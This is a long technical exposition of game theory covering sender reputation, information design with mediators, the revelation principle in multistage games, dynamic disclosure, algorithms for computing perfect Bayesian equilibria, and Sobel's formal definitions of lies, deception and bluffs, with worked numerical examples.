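A sender who meets many receivers can also build a reputation for telling the truth. Best and Quigley (2017) give the example of an online seller who describes goods as high or low quality. The seller's only reason not to lie about bad goods is that bad reviews will make future customers ignore the descriptions.

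Suppose the sender in the approval example offers a new product to a new receiver in each round. Chance draws each product's state independently, and later receivers can see every past report and whether it was true. A false "good" report earns the sender 1 immediately. If receivers then ignore the sender forever, the sender loses the average of 1/2 per round that honesty would have earned. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if the sender values each round at least two thirds as much as the one before.

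But however patient the sender is, it can't earn more than 1/2 per round on average. To win approval in 75 percent of cases, it would have to report "good" in half of the bad cases and "bad" in the other half. It would be willing to report "bad" only if receivers treated it worse after a false "good", by enough to cancel the immediate gain of 1. These punishments wipe out the gain from false reports, even though receivers expected some reports to be false. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Honestly Dishonest*, prove that with this kind of public record, repetition gives the sender its best payoff under commitment if and only if honest reporting is already the best rule.

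This conclusion changes if there is a slight chance that the sender always follows a fixed rule, reporting "good" in every good case and in 49 percent of the bad ones. A version of Fudenberg and Levine's theorem that covers randomised rules then implies that a sufficiently patient sender gets close to 74.5 percent approval in every Nash equilibrium. The sender can copy the rule, and a single false report doesn't expose the sender because someone following the rule makes false reports too. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti study this kind of imitation in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, where reputation replaces the commitment that Bayesian persuasion assumes.

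According to Wolitzky, Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that such a reputation eventually disappears if opponents observe the player's moves only through noisy signals. Once its reputation is secure, the player gains by breaking the rule now and then, and opponents gradually learn from these breaches that it was not committed. A patient player still earns a high average payoff, because the reputation lasts through the rounds that matter most to it. A reputation can last permanently if the player's type occasionally changes or if opponents see only recent history.

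The sender can also do better if receivers see less of its record. *Persuasion for the long run*, the 2024 version of Best and Quigley's work, shows that if the record contains only coarse summary statistics, as online ratings often do, a long-run sender can achieve its best payoff under commitment without punishments that lower its payoff. In the approval example, suppose a website shows only whether the seller called more than half of its last hundred bad products "good". The seller can then make fifty false reports without penalty, and it stops there because future buyers would no longer trust it after one more. Buyers don't know how many false reports the seller has already made, so they assign probability 2/3 to a "good" report being true, and they approve.

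## What changes when players can be told about each other's moves?

A website that summarises a seller's record controls what buyers learn about the seller's past moves. Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, deals only with what a receiver learns about the state. In the general problem, called information design, a designer chooses what each player learns and when, but can't change the players' options or payoffs. In a game with several stages, the designer can disclose moves as well as states. For example, the organiser of a vote can decide how much later voters learn about earlier votes.

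### A message about obedience

*Information design in multistage games* (Makris and Renou, 2023) begins with a game that has no state, so only a move can be disclosed. Player 1 chooses top or bottom, and player 2 then chooses left or right. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 learns nothing about player 1's choice, player 1 chooses bottom, which earns it 1 more than top whatever player 2 does. Player 2 expects this and goes right, so each player gets 1.

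If player 2 sees player 1's choice, it plays left after top and right after bottom. Player 1 then earns 2 from top and 1 from bottom, so it chooses top and both players get 2.

Player 1 does even better if player 2 learns only part of what happened. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and privately tells player 1 to play top or bottom. The mediator then sees player 1's move and tells player 2 to go left if player 1 obeyed and right otherwise.

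- Player 1, told to play top, earns 2 by obeying. If it plays bottom instead, player 2 goes right and player 1 earns 1.
- Player 1, told to play bottom, earns 3 by obeying, which is the highest payoff in the game.
- Player 2, told to go left, knows only that player 1 obeyed, so top and bottom are equally likely. Left earns it 1 on average and right always earns it 1, so it is willing to go left.

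Player 1 averages 5/2 and player 2 averages 1. No other information could give player 1 more, because player 2 can always secure 1 by going right, and the best mixture of outcomes for player 1 that gives player 2 at least 1 is half top-left and half bottom-left.

In equilibrium player 2 never hears "right", so its belief after that message is off-path. Going right is optimal for player 2 only if it believes there is at least a 1/2 probability that player 1 chose bottom. Even sequential equilibrium allows this belief, because player 1 could have disobeyed either instruction and nothing determines which mistake is more likely. But if player 2 were sure that player 1 had been told to play bottom and had played top, it would go left. The designer can remove the doubt by sending "right" only if player 1 was told to play top and chose bottom. Player 2 then knows that player 1 chose bottom. Player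 1 still obeys an instruction to play bottom, since top would earn it 2 instead of 3.

The mediator's messages also allow a worse equilibrium, in which player 2 ignores them and always goes right, player 1 always plays bottom, and each gets 1. If player 2 sees the move itself, sequential rationality rules this out. *Informational Puts* (2024) shows that in some games played over time, the designer can make the play it wants the only equilibrium. The designer promises to release information if players depart from that play, which insures each player against the risk that later players will act differently.

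### Bayes correlated equilibrium

There are too many possible information structures to check one by one. Bayes correlated equilibrium replaces them all with one imaginary mediator. In a game with a single stage, the mediator knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player, using a rule that the players know. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow its recommendation when the others follow theirs. If *p*(ω) is the probability of state ω and μ(*a* | ω) is the probability of recommending the actions *a* in that state, this means that

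Σ *p*(ω) μ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ | ω) × [*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ, ω) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0

for every player *i*, every recommendation *a*ᵢ and every alternative *a*ᵢ′. The sum runs over all states and all recommendations *a*₋ᵢ to the other players.

In the approval example, suppose the mediator recommends approval with probability *g* in the good state and *b* in the bad state. The receiver obeys a recommendation to approve if ½*g* − 2 × ½*b* is at least 0, which is the same limit a committed sender faces. Whenever this condition holds, the receiver also obeys a recommendation to reject.

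Makris and Renou credit Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris with proving in 2016 that these rules produce exactly the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium when players receive extra information of any kind. The result helps both designers and outside observers who know the rules of a game but not what the players know. Makris and Renou give the example of the weekly auctions in which central banks lend to commercial banks. The auction rules are public, but what the banks know about each other is not.

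The revelation principle lets us consider only messages that recommend an action. Suppose a receiver sees a report with ten possible grades and approves after any of the top three. The designer can replace those three grades with the single message "approve". The receiver was willing to approve after each grade, so it is still willing when it knows only that one of the three occurred.

Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson extended the revelation principle in 1986 to games with several stages and players who have private information. Whatever messages the players can exchange, any equilibrium outcome can also arise if they honestly report what they know to a mediator, who replies only with recommended actions, which they follow. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) explains this with a hypothetical assistant for each player, who handles messages exactly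 as the player would have and then tells the player how to act. Players have no reason to lie to their own assistants, and merging the assistants into one mediator only removes opportunities to cheat.

### Why the mediator must speak at every stage

In the multi-stage version by Makris and Renou, the mediator knows every past state, signal, move and recommendation, and makes a new recommendation after every possible sequence of events (a history). Players who have always obeyed must be willing to obey again. Makris and Renou prove that the equilibria meeting this condition give exactly the outcomes that are possible when players receive additional signals of any kind.

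One half of the proof is easy, since recommendations are themselves signals. The other half starts with any set of signals and adds an imaginary player who sees everything, has no stake in the outcome and reports to the mediator. The mediator can then generate the signals from these reports, and the 1986 principle turns the signals into recommendations.

For the game with top and bottom, Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, an earlier version of the paper, reduce the problem to three inequalities. If TL is the probability of top-left, and so on, an outcome is possible exactly when

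TL ≥ BL, BR ≥ TR and TL ≥ TR

Under the first two, player 2 is willing to obey "left" and "right". Under the third, player 1 expects at least as much from obeying "top" as the 1 it could secure by playing bottom.

A mediator who gives each player a complete plan at the start and then stays silent achieves much less. Player 2 can't see player 1's move, so its plan is either left or right. Player 1 then gains by playing bottom whatever its instructions, so the mediator can achieve only bottom-right. A mediator who must rely on the players' reports does no better, because player 1 could play bottom and report top. To do better, the mediator must find out about disobedience and respond before player 2 moves. Plans given at the start are enough if chance settles all states and signals at the outset and everybody sees every past move.

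The designer can't change the order of moves. If player 2 moves first, player 1 always plays bottom, and each player gets 1 under any information. The designer also can't disclose something that chance has not yet decided. In one of Makris and Renou's examples, a player wins with probability 1/2 after one action and 1/6 after another, so the player's best chance of winning is 1/2. A signal that helped determine the result could raise this to 2/3 without changing either action's average chance of winning, but it would be part of the game itself and not just information about it.

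### A price that the buyer did not expect

Makris and Renou also apply their method to bargaining, using conditional probability PBE. A seller names a price, and a buyer accepts or rejects it. Neither knows what the product is worth to the buyer. Suppose it is worth 2 or 6, with equal probability, and costs the seller nothing. By choosing what information to give the players, a designer can produce any expected payoffs in which the seller gets at least about 2, the buyer gets at least 0, and the two together get no more than 4.

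If the seller learns the value, for example, it can charge that value and keep the whole 4. At the other extreme, the seller charges just under 2 because the buyer would take any higher price as proof that the product is worth only 2. The "no signalling what you don't know" condition would rule out this belief, as it did in the pointless-fee example, because the seller doesn't know the value either.

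With these numbers, though, the designer can get the same division without the odd belief, because its messages can depend on the price. If the seller asks for 3, the designer tells the buyer to reject whenever the product is worth 2 and in a third of the cases where it is worth 6. Products the buyer is told to reject are then worth 3 on average, so the buyer may as well obey. The seller makes a sale a third of the time and earns 1 on average. Similar messages limit the seller to about 1.07 at any price between 2 and 4. At 4 or more the designer can stay silent, because the buyer knows the product is worth only 4 on average and can reject without being told to.

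### Which equilibrium concepts allow the shortcut?

Makris and Renou prove their main theorem for Nash equilibrium, then extend it to weak PBE and conditional probability PBE. They leave out sequential equilibrium because Sugaya and Wolitzky found that the revelation principle fails for it.

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, player 1 chooses A, B or C, and C is always a bad choice. The mediator then chooses A or B, and player 1 gains one point if the two choices differ. Player 2 learns only whether they differ, and can then punish player 1. Punishing costs player 1 one point. It also costs player 2 one point, unless player 1 chose C and a coin that only player 1 saw came up heads.

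The mediator wants to tell player 1 to play A or B at random and have player 2 match that choice, with no punishment. Player 1 will obey only if player 2 would punish a mismatch, and player 2 would do so only if certain that player 1 had chosen C and seen heads.

In a sequential equilibrium, this certainty has to come from independent mistakes. The mediator learns the result of the coin toss only from player 1's report, but if player 1 had chosen C by mistake, it would report whatever made punishment least likely. Player 2 could therefore assign heads a probability of at most 1/2, so it wouldn't punish.

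The mediator can solve this with one extra message, a "free pass" promising player 1 that its reports will have no consequences, so that player 1 has no reason to lie. Suppose the mediator issues a free pass by mistake, player 1 chooses C by mistake and truthfully reports heads, and the mediator breaks its promise by mistake and tells player 2 to punish. Sugaya and Wolitzky give each of these three mistakes a probability of 1/*k*, and ordinary disobedience a probability of about 1/*k*⁴. The three mistakes together have a probability of about 1/*k*³, so as *k* grows, player 2 becomes certain that they, rather than disobedience, led to the instruction to punish. The mediator never issues a free pass in equilibrium, but the outcome can't be achieved unless the mediator is able to issue one.

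Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the revelation principle does hold for conditional probability PBE. It also holds for sequential equilibrium in several kinds of game, including single-player games and games where players only report private information and a mediator then chooses the outcome. For other games, they show that an outcome is possible in sequential equilibrium with some system of messages exactly when it is possible in a Nash equilibrium in which players receive simple recommendations and never take a "codominated" action. Roughly, an action is codominated if no belief that fits what the player has seen could justify it, assuming nobody takes such actions later.

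When a mediator is available, conditional probability PBE and sequential equilibrium therefore allow the same outcomes. This weakens the dispute over whether mistakes are independent, because the mediator's messages can be the common cause that correlated mistakes need. In the version of the investment game where firm B earns 2 by staying out if C invests, conditional probability PBE let all three firms invest with certainty and sequential equilibrium did not. Suppose that game has a mediator who might mistakenly tell both A and B to stay out. If B stays out on its own initiative and the mediator tells C to stay out, C has reason to think that A is out too. B would obey a mistaken instruction to stay out because it would think it likelier that the mediator had told only B, in which case C would invest.

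All this assumes that the mediator can make mistakes. In Makris and Renou's model, the extra signals follow a fixed rule, so a player who receives an unexpected signal must conclude that another player deviated from their strategy.

### When nobody has fixed the order of moves

An outside analyst may not know the order in which players move. Makris and Renou mention the Brexit negotiations as a case where it was hard to specify a game at all. In *Sequential Information Design*, Doval and Ely (2020) assume that the analyst knows the possible results and each player's payoffs from them, but not what the players know or the order in which they act. They characterise every outcome that can arise in equilibrium under some order of moves and some information structure.

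The characterisation in "Sequential Information Design" covers only games that meet three conditions, called "no delegation", "know your action" and "no partial commitments". Roughly, players take their own actions, know which action they are taking, and can't bind themselves by giving up some options early. Examples in the *Supplement to "Sequential Information Design"* (2020) show that if any one of these conditions fails, equilibria can lead to outcomes outside the characterisation.

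The two approaches suit different problems. An analyst who knows the rules of an auction would get weaker predictions by allowing for every other kind of auction. According to Makris and Renou, Doval and Ely's method also doesn't cover games in which the players' actions change the state, as when two firms invest before a merger. Merotto and Wolitzky show that the version of PBE Doval and Ely use is equivalent to conditional probability PBE.

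### News about a state that changes

Jeffrey Ely's *Beeps* (2017) is about a designer who discloses information over time while the state changes. In its main example, a worker stops working to check email once a new message seems likely enough, and an employer who controls the alert does better by delaying it.

Suppose the product in the approval example is good when sales begin. Each month, starting with the first, it turns bad with probability 1/10 and never recovers. The receiver decides every month whether to approve it for that month, with the same payoffs as before. The sender sees the state and has committed to a disclosure rule.

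| Rule | Months of approval, on average | Receiver's total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 3 | 1.3 |
| Report bad news at once | 9 | 9 |
| Report bad news three months late | 12 | 3 |
| Report just enough bad news | 12.8 | 1.3 |

If the sender never reports anything, the receiver's belief that the product is good falls to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and then 0.66. Approval requires a belief of at least 2/3, so it stops in the fourth month. If the sender reports bad news three months late, a receiver that has heard nothing knows that the product was good three months ago, so its belief never falls below 0.73 and it keeps approving until the report arrives.

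The last rule in the table keeps the belief at exactly 2/3 from the fourth month on. The sender reveals about 5 percent of the bad cases in that month, and a quarter of those still hidden in each later month. No rule can do better, because in every month, as in the one-shot case, the chance of approval is at most 3/2 times the chance that the product is still good. The sender should therefore say nothing while silence wins approval, and afterwards reveal only as much as approval requires.

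Farhadi and Teneketzis (2020), in *Dynamic Information Design*, review the literature on such problems. Ely extends the concave closure to these problems. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2017) study the "greedy" rule, which reveals as little as possible while maximising the sender's payoff in the current period. This rule is optimal in many cases, including the example above, but not in all.

Both papers assume that the receiver cares only about the current period, or that a new receiver arrives each time. A receiver that looks ahead will accept worse information now in return for better information later. In an example by Makris and Renou, a decision-maker acts twice while the state stays the same. The centre action gives a payoff of 1 in one state, the right action gives 1 in the other, and the left action always gives 0. If the states are equally likely, guessing twice gives an expected total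 of 1. A decision-maker who will learn the state only after playing left also gets 1, all from the second choice, and is therefore willing to play left first.

Farhadi and Teneketzis solve a problem in which both sides look ahead. A detector wants to announce as accurately as possible when a state has turned from good to bad. The detector loses 1 for a false alarm and a fixed amount for each period of delay. A principal sees the state and wants the announcement to come as late as possible. The principal's best rule is to reveal nothing until a certain date, send one randomised message then, and tell the truth from then on.

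The same kind of rule works in the monthly example if the receiver looks ahead and can't return once it has rejected. The sender can stay silent for nine months, say "still good" in the tenth month in all good cases and 54 percent of bad ones, and report truthfully after that. The receiver expects to lose money between the fourth month and the tenth, but it keeps approving because the accurate reports that follow will make up the loss. Average approval is again 12.8 months, and the receiver's total payoff is again 1.3. The only difference is that the mistaken approvals come earlier, so a sender that cares less about the future than the receiver does would prefer this rule.

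Impatience can also lead a sender to be open. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, a sender learns gradually about a product that the receiver adopts once. If the sender is impatient enough and its estimate follows a random walk, it does best to reveal everything it knows in every period until the receiver adopts.

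## How is an equilibrium computed when beliefs depend on past strategies?

So far we have mostly found equilibria by guessing their form and checking that nobody gains by deviating. This becomes hard in games with many rounds, partly because strategies and beliefs then depend on each other across all the rounds.

The number of possible histories also grows with every round. Suppose two players each publicly choose between two moves in every round, and each has a private type that takes one of two values and may change every round. By round 11 there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences of past moves and 2¹¹ possible sequences of a player's own types. A strategy must specify what to do for every combination, which is about 2.1 billion cases for that round alone. According to *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos,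 2015), no universal algorithm splits the search for PBE into separate rounds. The known methods find PBE of a special form.

### Signalling between partners

These methods come from control theory, where the players are often partners with a single goal. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem that shows why partners also signal through their actions. Chance draws a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, say, standard deviation 5. The first partner sees the number and can shift it. The second partner sees the shifted number plus a random error with standard deviation 1, and guesses the shifted number. The team's loss is 0.04 times the square of the shift, plus the square of the mistake in the guess.

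If the first partner does nothing, the second partner's best guess leaves an average cost of 25/26, or about 0.96. Rules that make each action proportional to what the partner sees do hardly any better. But if the first partner moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, the second partner can tell the two apart almost without error. The average cost is then about 0.40, nearly all of it from moving the number. This result was surprising because proportional rules are the best ones when a single controller remembers everything it has seen.

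Partners can agree on their strategies in advance, and neither has a reason to break the agreement. As Tavafoghi and colleagues point out, they need no plan for situations the agreement never leads to. In a game, each player chooses its own strategy privately, so players also need beliefs and replies for unexpected moves.

### The common-information method

*Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2016) traces the method to 2013 work on teams by Nayyar and colleagues. The method starts from what an outsider would know from public information alone.

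1. Split each player's knowledge into a public part, such as past moves, and a private part, such as the player's own type.
2. From the public part alone, work out the probability of each type for each player. Everyone can calculate this public belief, including the player whose type it concerns.
3. Treat the public belief as the position in the game, like the arrangement of pieces in chess. How the players reached it no longer matters.
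4. For each position, let every player choose a rule that gives an action for each of its possible types. In the approval example, the sender's rule is the pair *g* and *b*. Other players can predict the rule without knowing the type.
5. Begin with the last round. For every possible public belief, find rules that are best replies to one another, and note what each type earns. Then go back one round, add these earnings to that round's payoffs, and solve again.

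Once the first round is solved, we start from the prior and work forwards, reading off the rules and updating the public belief after each move. In round 11, a player's choice depends only on its current type and one probability for each player, rather than on which of 2.1 billion situations it is in. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, prove that a player facing opponents who play this way gains nothing by using more of its history. The method therefore produces PBE even though players are free to use more complicated strategies.

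### When beliefs don't depend on strategies

The method is simplest when players can update the public belief without knowing anyone's strategy. We can then calculate all the beliefs first and find the strategies by working backwards.

This happens, for example, if two firms' costs are drawn afresh every month. A firm's price may reveal this month's cost but not next month's, so no firm has a reason to signal. It also happens if all private information becomes public one round later. Ouyang and colleagues' general condition for no signalling is that private information stops affecting anyone's payoffs, including its owner's, after the current round.

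Information that directly affects only its owner's payoff can still lead to signalling. If a rival's cost is permanent, knowing it helps you predict the rival's future prices, even if the cost doesn't enter your own payoff. The rival then has a reason to consider how today's price will affect your beliefs.

### When they do

Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the harder case with two devices that share a radio channel for two rounds. A packet arrives at each device with probability 1/2 in every round, and a device can store only one. If exactly one device transmits, its packet gets through and both devices get a payoff of 1. If both transmit, neither packet gets through. A device still holding a packet when another arrives loses the new one, and its payoff falls by 2. Each device sees whether the other transmitted, but not whether the other holds a packet.

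Suppose a device starts with a packet with probability 1/2 and stays silent in the first round. If devices with a packet always transmit in that round, it must have been empty, so it holds a packet in the second round only if one has just arrived, which has probability 1/2. If devices with a packet never transmit in the first round, its silence gives no information, and it holds a packet in the second round with probability 3/4. In the second round, a device with a packet wants to transmit if the other transmits with probability below 2/3. Devices with a packet therefore always transmit if each believes the other has one with probability 1/2, and transmit with probability 8/9 if that belief is 3/4.

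We therefore can't calculate the second-round beliefs before we know the first-round rules, so each backward step has to find both at once. The rules must be best replies given how everyone will update their beliefs, and the updates must follow from the rules by Bayes' rule. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that one such step is as hard as finding a PBE of a two-stage game, but we never have to solve the whole game at once. Vasal and colleagues show that their version of the procedure can find every equilibrium of this form. For games without a last round, they replace the backward steps with a single equation that applies in every round.

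The method also needs a way to update beliefs after a move that has zero probability under the predicted rule. Ouyang and colleagues allow any belief consistent with the game's rules, provided that all players share it. Sinha and Anastasopoulos use a simpler convention, in which players learn nothing from such a move and update the belief only to account for changes in the type itself.

This convention is convenient but eliminates many equilibria. In Spence's example, with equal numbers of low and high types, an employer who learned nothing from an unexpected education level would offer a wage of 1.5. A low type could then study to level 0.01 and get 1.49 after the cost of education, instead of 1, so the separating equilibrium would fail if that level were available. The convention is harmless in games where every move has positive probability, because it never applies there.

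### Who has to notice a surprise

A public belief is useful only if players can rely on it. Ouyang and colleagues and Vasal and colleagues assume that everyone sees all moves, that each player knows its own type, and that types change independently of one another given the moves. A player then can't learn anything about the other players' types from its private information, so its own belief about a rival is the same as the public belief.

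Tavafoghi and colleagues drop these assumptions and allow hidden moves and noisy observations. Their crucial assumption is that if one player can detect a departure from the expected strategies, all players can detect it at the same time from public information. Without it, firm C might see that B has not invested while A, who has another move to make, sees nothing. The public belief would still treat B as having invested. C would know that this was wrong and A would not, so no single belief would describe what both of them think.

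They also show how to shorten private information. A player may replace its private history with a summary if four conditions hold:

- The player can update the summary from the old summary and the latest observation.
- The summary predicts the next public observation and everyone's next summaries as well as the full history would.
- It predicts the current payoff equally well.
- It says as much about the other players' summaries as the full history does.

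In the game with two billion situations, a player's current type meets these conditions, so the player can forget its earlier types. If a player's payoffs don't depend on its own type, and types change independently, the summary can be empty, and the player can act as if it had no private information.

### A game of two rounds

The first zero-sum game from the section on long games is small enough to solve by hand. The informed row player wins 1 at top-left in state 1 and at bottom-right in state 2. Here the game lasts two rounds, and each state has a prior probability of 1/2.

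In the last round the row player has no reason to hide the state, so it plays top in state 1 and bottom in state 2. If the public belief assigns probability *p* to state 1, the column player loses *p* on average by playing left and 1 − *p* by playing right. It chooses the smaller loss, so the last round is worth min(*p*, 1 − *p*) to the row player.

In the first round, the row player's rule is to play top with probability *s* in state 1 and *t* in state 2. The table compares three such rules, assuming the column player predicts the rule and replies as well as it can.

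| Rule in the first round | First round | Belief afterwards | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal: *s* = *t* = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Reveal partly: *s* = 3/4, *t* = 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 or 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| Reveal: *s* = 1, *t* = 0 | 1/2 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

If *s* is 1/2 + *d* and *t* is 1/2 − *d*, the row player gains *d*/2 in the first round and loses *d* in the second. Rules that aren't symmetric around 1/2 do no better, so concealing is the only best rule. The row player averages 3/8 per round here, compared with 1/4 in a very long game.

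To complete the equilibrium we need the column player's strategy. Suppose it plays left with probability 1/2 in the first round. After concealment its belief is still 1/2, so it is indifferent between left and right in the second round. It can therefore play left with probability 1/4 after top and 3/4 after bottom. In state 1, the row player then gets 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 by playing top twice and 0 + 3/4 = 3/4 by playing bottom first and top second. The two totals are also equal in state 2, so the row player is willing to conceal. If the column player instead played left half the time whatever it had seen, a row player in state 1 could get 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 by playing top twice, and would stop concealing.

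### When no equilibrium has the required form

In this equilibrium, the public belief is 1/2 after both top and bottom, so the column player learns nothing from the move, but it replies differently to the two moves. The common-information method does not allow this, because it requires players to follow the same rule whenever the public belief is the same.

No other equilibrium avoids the problem. In a zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the row player the same total, here 3/4, and the row player gets this only by concealing its information. If the column player then replied in the same way after both moves, the row player could use its information in the first round without losing anything later, and would gain by doing so in at least one state.

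This contradicts a theorem that Tavafoghi and colleagues state, that every zero-sum game in their model has an equilibrium of the required form. They argue that the total payoff of a zero-sum game is unique and so changes continuously with the public belief. That is true of min(*p*, 1 − *p*), but the row player's payoff in each state jumps at *p* = 1/2. In state 1, the row player wins 1 in the last round if *p* is just below 1/2, because the column player goes left, and 0 if *p* is just above. The first-round rule depends on these separate payoffs.

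The same game refutes a conjecture by Ouyang and colleagues that such equilibria always exist in their model, at least when the public position doesn't record past moves. They had noticed similar jumps and explained that the usual existence proofs fail because of them. In their radio example, suppose the second device holds a packet with probability 1/2. If the second device thinks the first is less than 2/3 likely to hold a packet, a first device that does hold one expects to earn 0 in the last round. If the second device thinks the probability is higher than 2/3, it stays silent, and the first expects to earn 1.

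One fix is to include the first move in the position along with the belief. The model permits this, but in a long game the position would again grow with every round, which the method was meant to prevent.

Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, so the only question is whether one exists in the required form. This is easier to guarantee when updating doesn't depend on strategies. Ouyang and colleagues also prove that such an equilibrium exists in games where no player's type affects that player's own payoff and no move affects the types, a class that includes cheap talk. Players ignore their private information in the equilibrium constructed in the proof, so for cheap talk it is a babbling equilibrium.

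Even when equilibria of this form exist, there may be others. Tavafoghi and colleagues give an example in which two players play the same game twice without any private information. Played once, the game has two equilibria, worth 10 and 2 to player 2. Suppose the players move to the equilibrium worth 10 if player 2 accepts 3 in the first round, and to the one worth 2 if it takes 10 instead. Player 2 will then accept, because it earns 13 in total rather than 12. The method misses this equilibrium because first-round moves don't affect second-round payoffs.

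They consider such arrangements implausible in complicated settings, because players would have to agree on the details beforehand and the arrangement fails if players misread each other's moves often enough. That is a fair reason to ignore rewards and punishments, but I don't think it applies to the two-round game, where the column player has to react to an uninformative move in every equilibrium. Excluding such reactions would leave no equilibrium to predict.

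### An algorithm that works on the whole game tree

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) presents an algorithm for two-player games that repeatedly goes through every position in the game, improving strategies and beliefs together. The method is not limited to equilibria of a special form.

Konicki and colleagues use Bonanno's definition of PBE because a program can test it by trying to build a plausibility ranking of the positions. They reject sequential equilibrium because its definition relies on the limit of an infinite sequence of assessments, which is awkward to compute or check, and weak PBE because it restricts off-path beliefs too little.

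The starting point is counterfactual regret minimization, a standard algorithm for games with hidden information such as poker. At each information set, it records each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then shifts towards the actions with the most regret, and after many repetitions it averages the strategies it has used. In two-player zero-sum games, this average approaches a Nash equilibrium. But the algorithm weights regret by the probability that the other player and chance lead to that information set. Where that probability is zero, the weighted regret is also zero, so the algorithm does not improve the strategy there, and the result can include an empty threat.

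Konicki and colleagues replace this weight with the player's belief, as if play had already reached the information set. Their algorithm also updates the beliefs after each repetition, using Bayes' rule on-path and, off-path, ranking the positions and dividing the probability equally among the most plausible ones. They prove that in two-player zero-sum games the result approaches a PBE, and that the largest gain still available at any information set shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of repetitions.

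Dividing the probability equally ignores the prior. In the game with the pointless fee, the state is good with probability 4/5, but after an unexpected failure to pay, the rule would set the receiver's belief that the state is good to 1/2. The receiver would then reject, so always paying the fee would count as an equilibrium. The algorithm need not reach this equilibrium, because it begins with every action equally likely and the sender soon finds that not paying is better, but the definition it uses still allows it.

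The proof covers only zero-sum games, so they tested the algorithm on about 2,000 games that are not zero-sum. These were simplified versions of a bidding game adapted from the card game Goofspiel, in which neither player sees the chance event before bidding. The table shows the largest amount a player could still gain by changing its action at a single information set, averaged over the games. Payoffs were on the order of 10.

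| Repetitions | Smaller games | Larger games |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

The remaining gains are about a thousandth of the payoffs, but most of the improvement comes early, and the figures don't show whether the gains would ever reach zero. The algorithm took longer than ordinary regret minimization, but the running times were of the same order of magnitude.

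They also used it to help build small models of games too large to write out. The procedure solves a model with few strategies, uses machine learning to find a good reply to the solution, adds that reply to the model, and repeats. In the Goofspiel-like game, models built by solving for a PBE mostly approached an equilibrium of the full game faster than models built by solving for an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a bargaining game, neither had a clear advantage. Konicki and colleagues suggest this is because the bargaining models had few information sets with more than one position, so beliefs mattered little.

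Each repetition takes longer as the number of positions grows, so the algorithm still slows down as the number of possible histories increases. It suits games short enough to write out as a tree, or already simplified models, while the common-information method suits long games in which a few probabilities can replace the full history.

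## Can a player be deceived in equilibrium?

In the semi-separating equilibrium of the approval example, a sender in the bad state claims "good" half the time, and the receiver approves 80 percent of "good" claims. The receiver knows how often senders lie, so it correctly assigns probability 2/3 to the good state after such a claim. Whether the sender has deceived the receiver depends on the definition of deception.

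### Lies, deception and bluffs

Sobel separates what a message says from what it does to beliefs and payoffs.

- A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and the sender believes that meaning is false.
- It deceives if another available message would have left the receiver's belief closer to the truth.
- It is damaging if another available message would have led to a reply that is better for the receiver in the actual state.
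- It is a charade if the sender would have done better with a different message had the receiver already known the state. A charade that also deceives is a bluff.

Some philosophers call a false statement a lie only if the speaker intends to deceive. Sobel leaves intentions out of his definition. He cites a study by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to judge whether the speakers in eight short stories had lied and found that the answers depended most on whether the speaker believed the statement to be false.

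"Closer to the truth" needs an exact meaning. In Sobel's test, a message *m* deceives in state *t* if there is another message *n*, after which the receiver would think *t* possible, such that

belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × ρ

where *p* is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that gives *t* no probability at all. In other words, *m* produces the same belief as *n* diluted with something false.

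In the bad state, the receiver's belief in the truth is 1/3 after a false claim but would have been 1 after silence, so the claim deceives, with *p* = 1/3. It is damaging, because the receiver loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average and would have lost nothing after silence. It is also a bluff, because no sender would give up 0.8 in payoff to make a false claim to a receiver that knew the state. A true claim doesn't deceive, but it is a charade, because a receiver that knew the state was good would approve without it, leaving the sender 0.2 better off.

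With more than two states, deception can help the receiver. Suppose the state is 2. Message A would leave the receiver thinking that states 1 and 2 are equally likely. Message B would leave it with probabilities of 1/4 for state 1, 1/4 for state 2 and 1/2 for state 3, which is an equal mixture of the belief after A and certainty that the state is 3. Sending B is deceptive, but a receiver that wants to choose a number close to the state would choose 2.25 after B and 1.5 after A, so B brings its choice closer to the true state. Sobel also defines strong deception, where the belief after some other message lies on a straight line between the belief after the message sent and certainty of the true state. Strong deception always hurts a receiver that replies optimally, provided that it changes the reply. With two states, the two definitions agree.

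The table applies the definitions to cases from earlier sections.

| Message | Lie | Deceives | Damaging | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim in the semi-separating equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True claim in the same equilibrium | No | No | No | No |
| Overstating by 0.08 when the receiver subtracts 0.08 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Withholding proof that a product is bad, when some sellers have no proof | No | Yes | No | No |
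| "Between 0.18 and 0.51" when the state is 0.19 | No | No | Yes | No |

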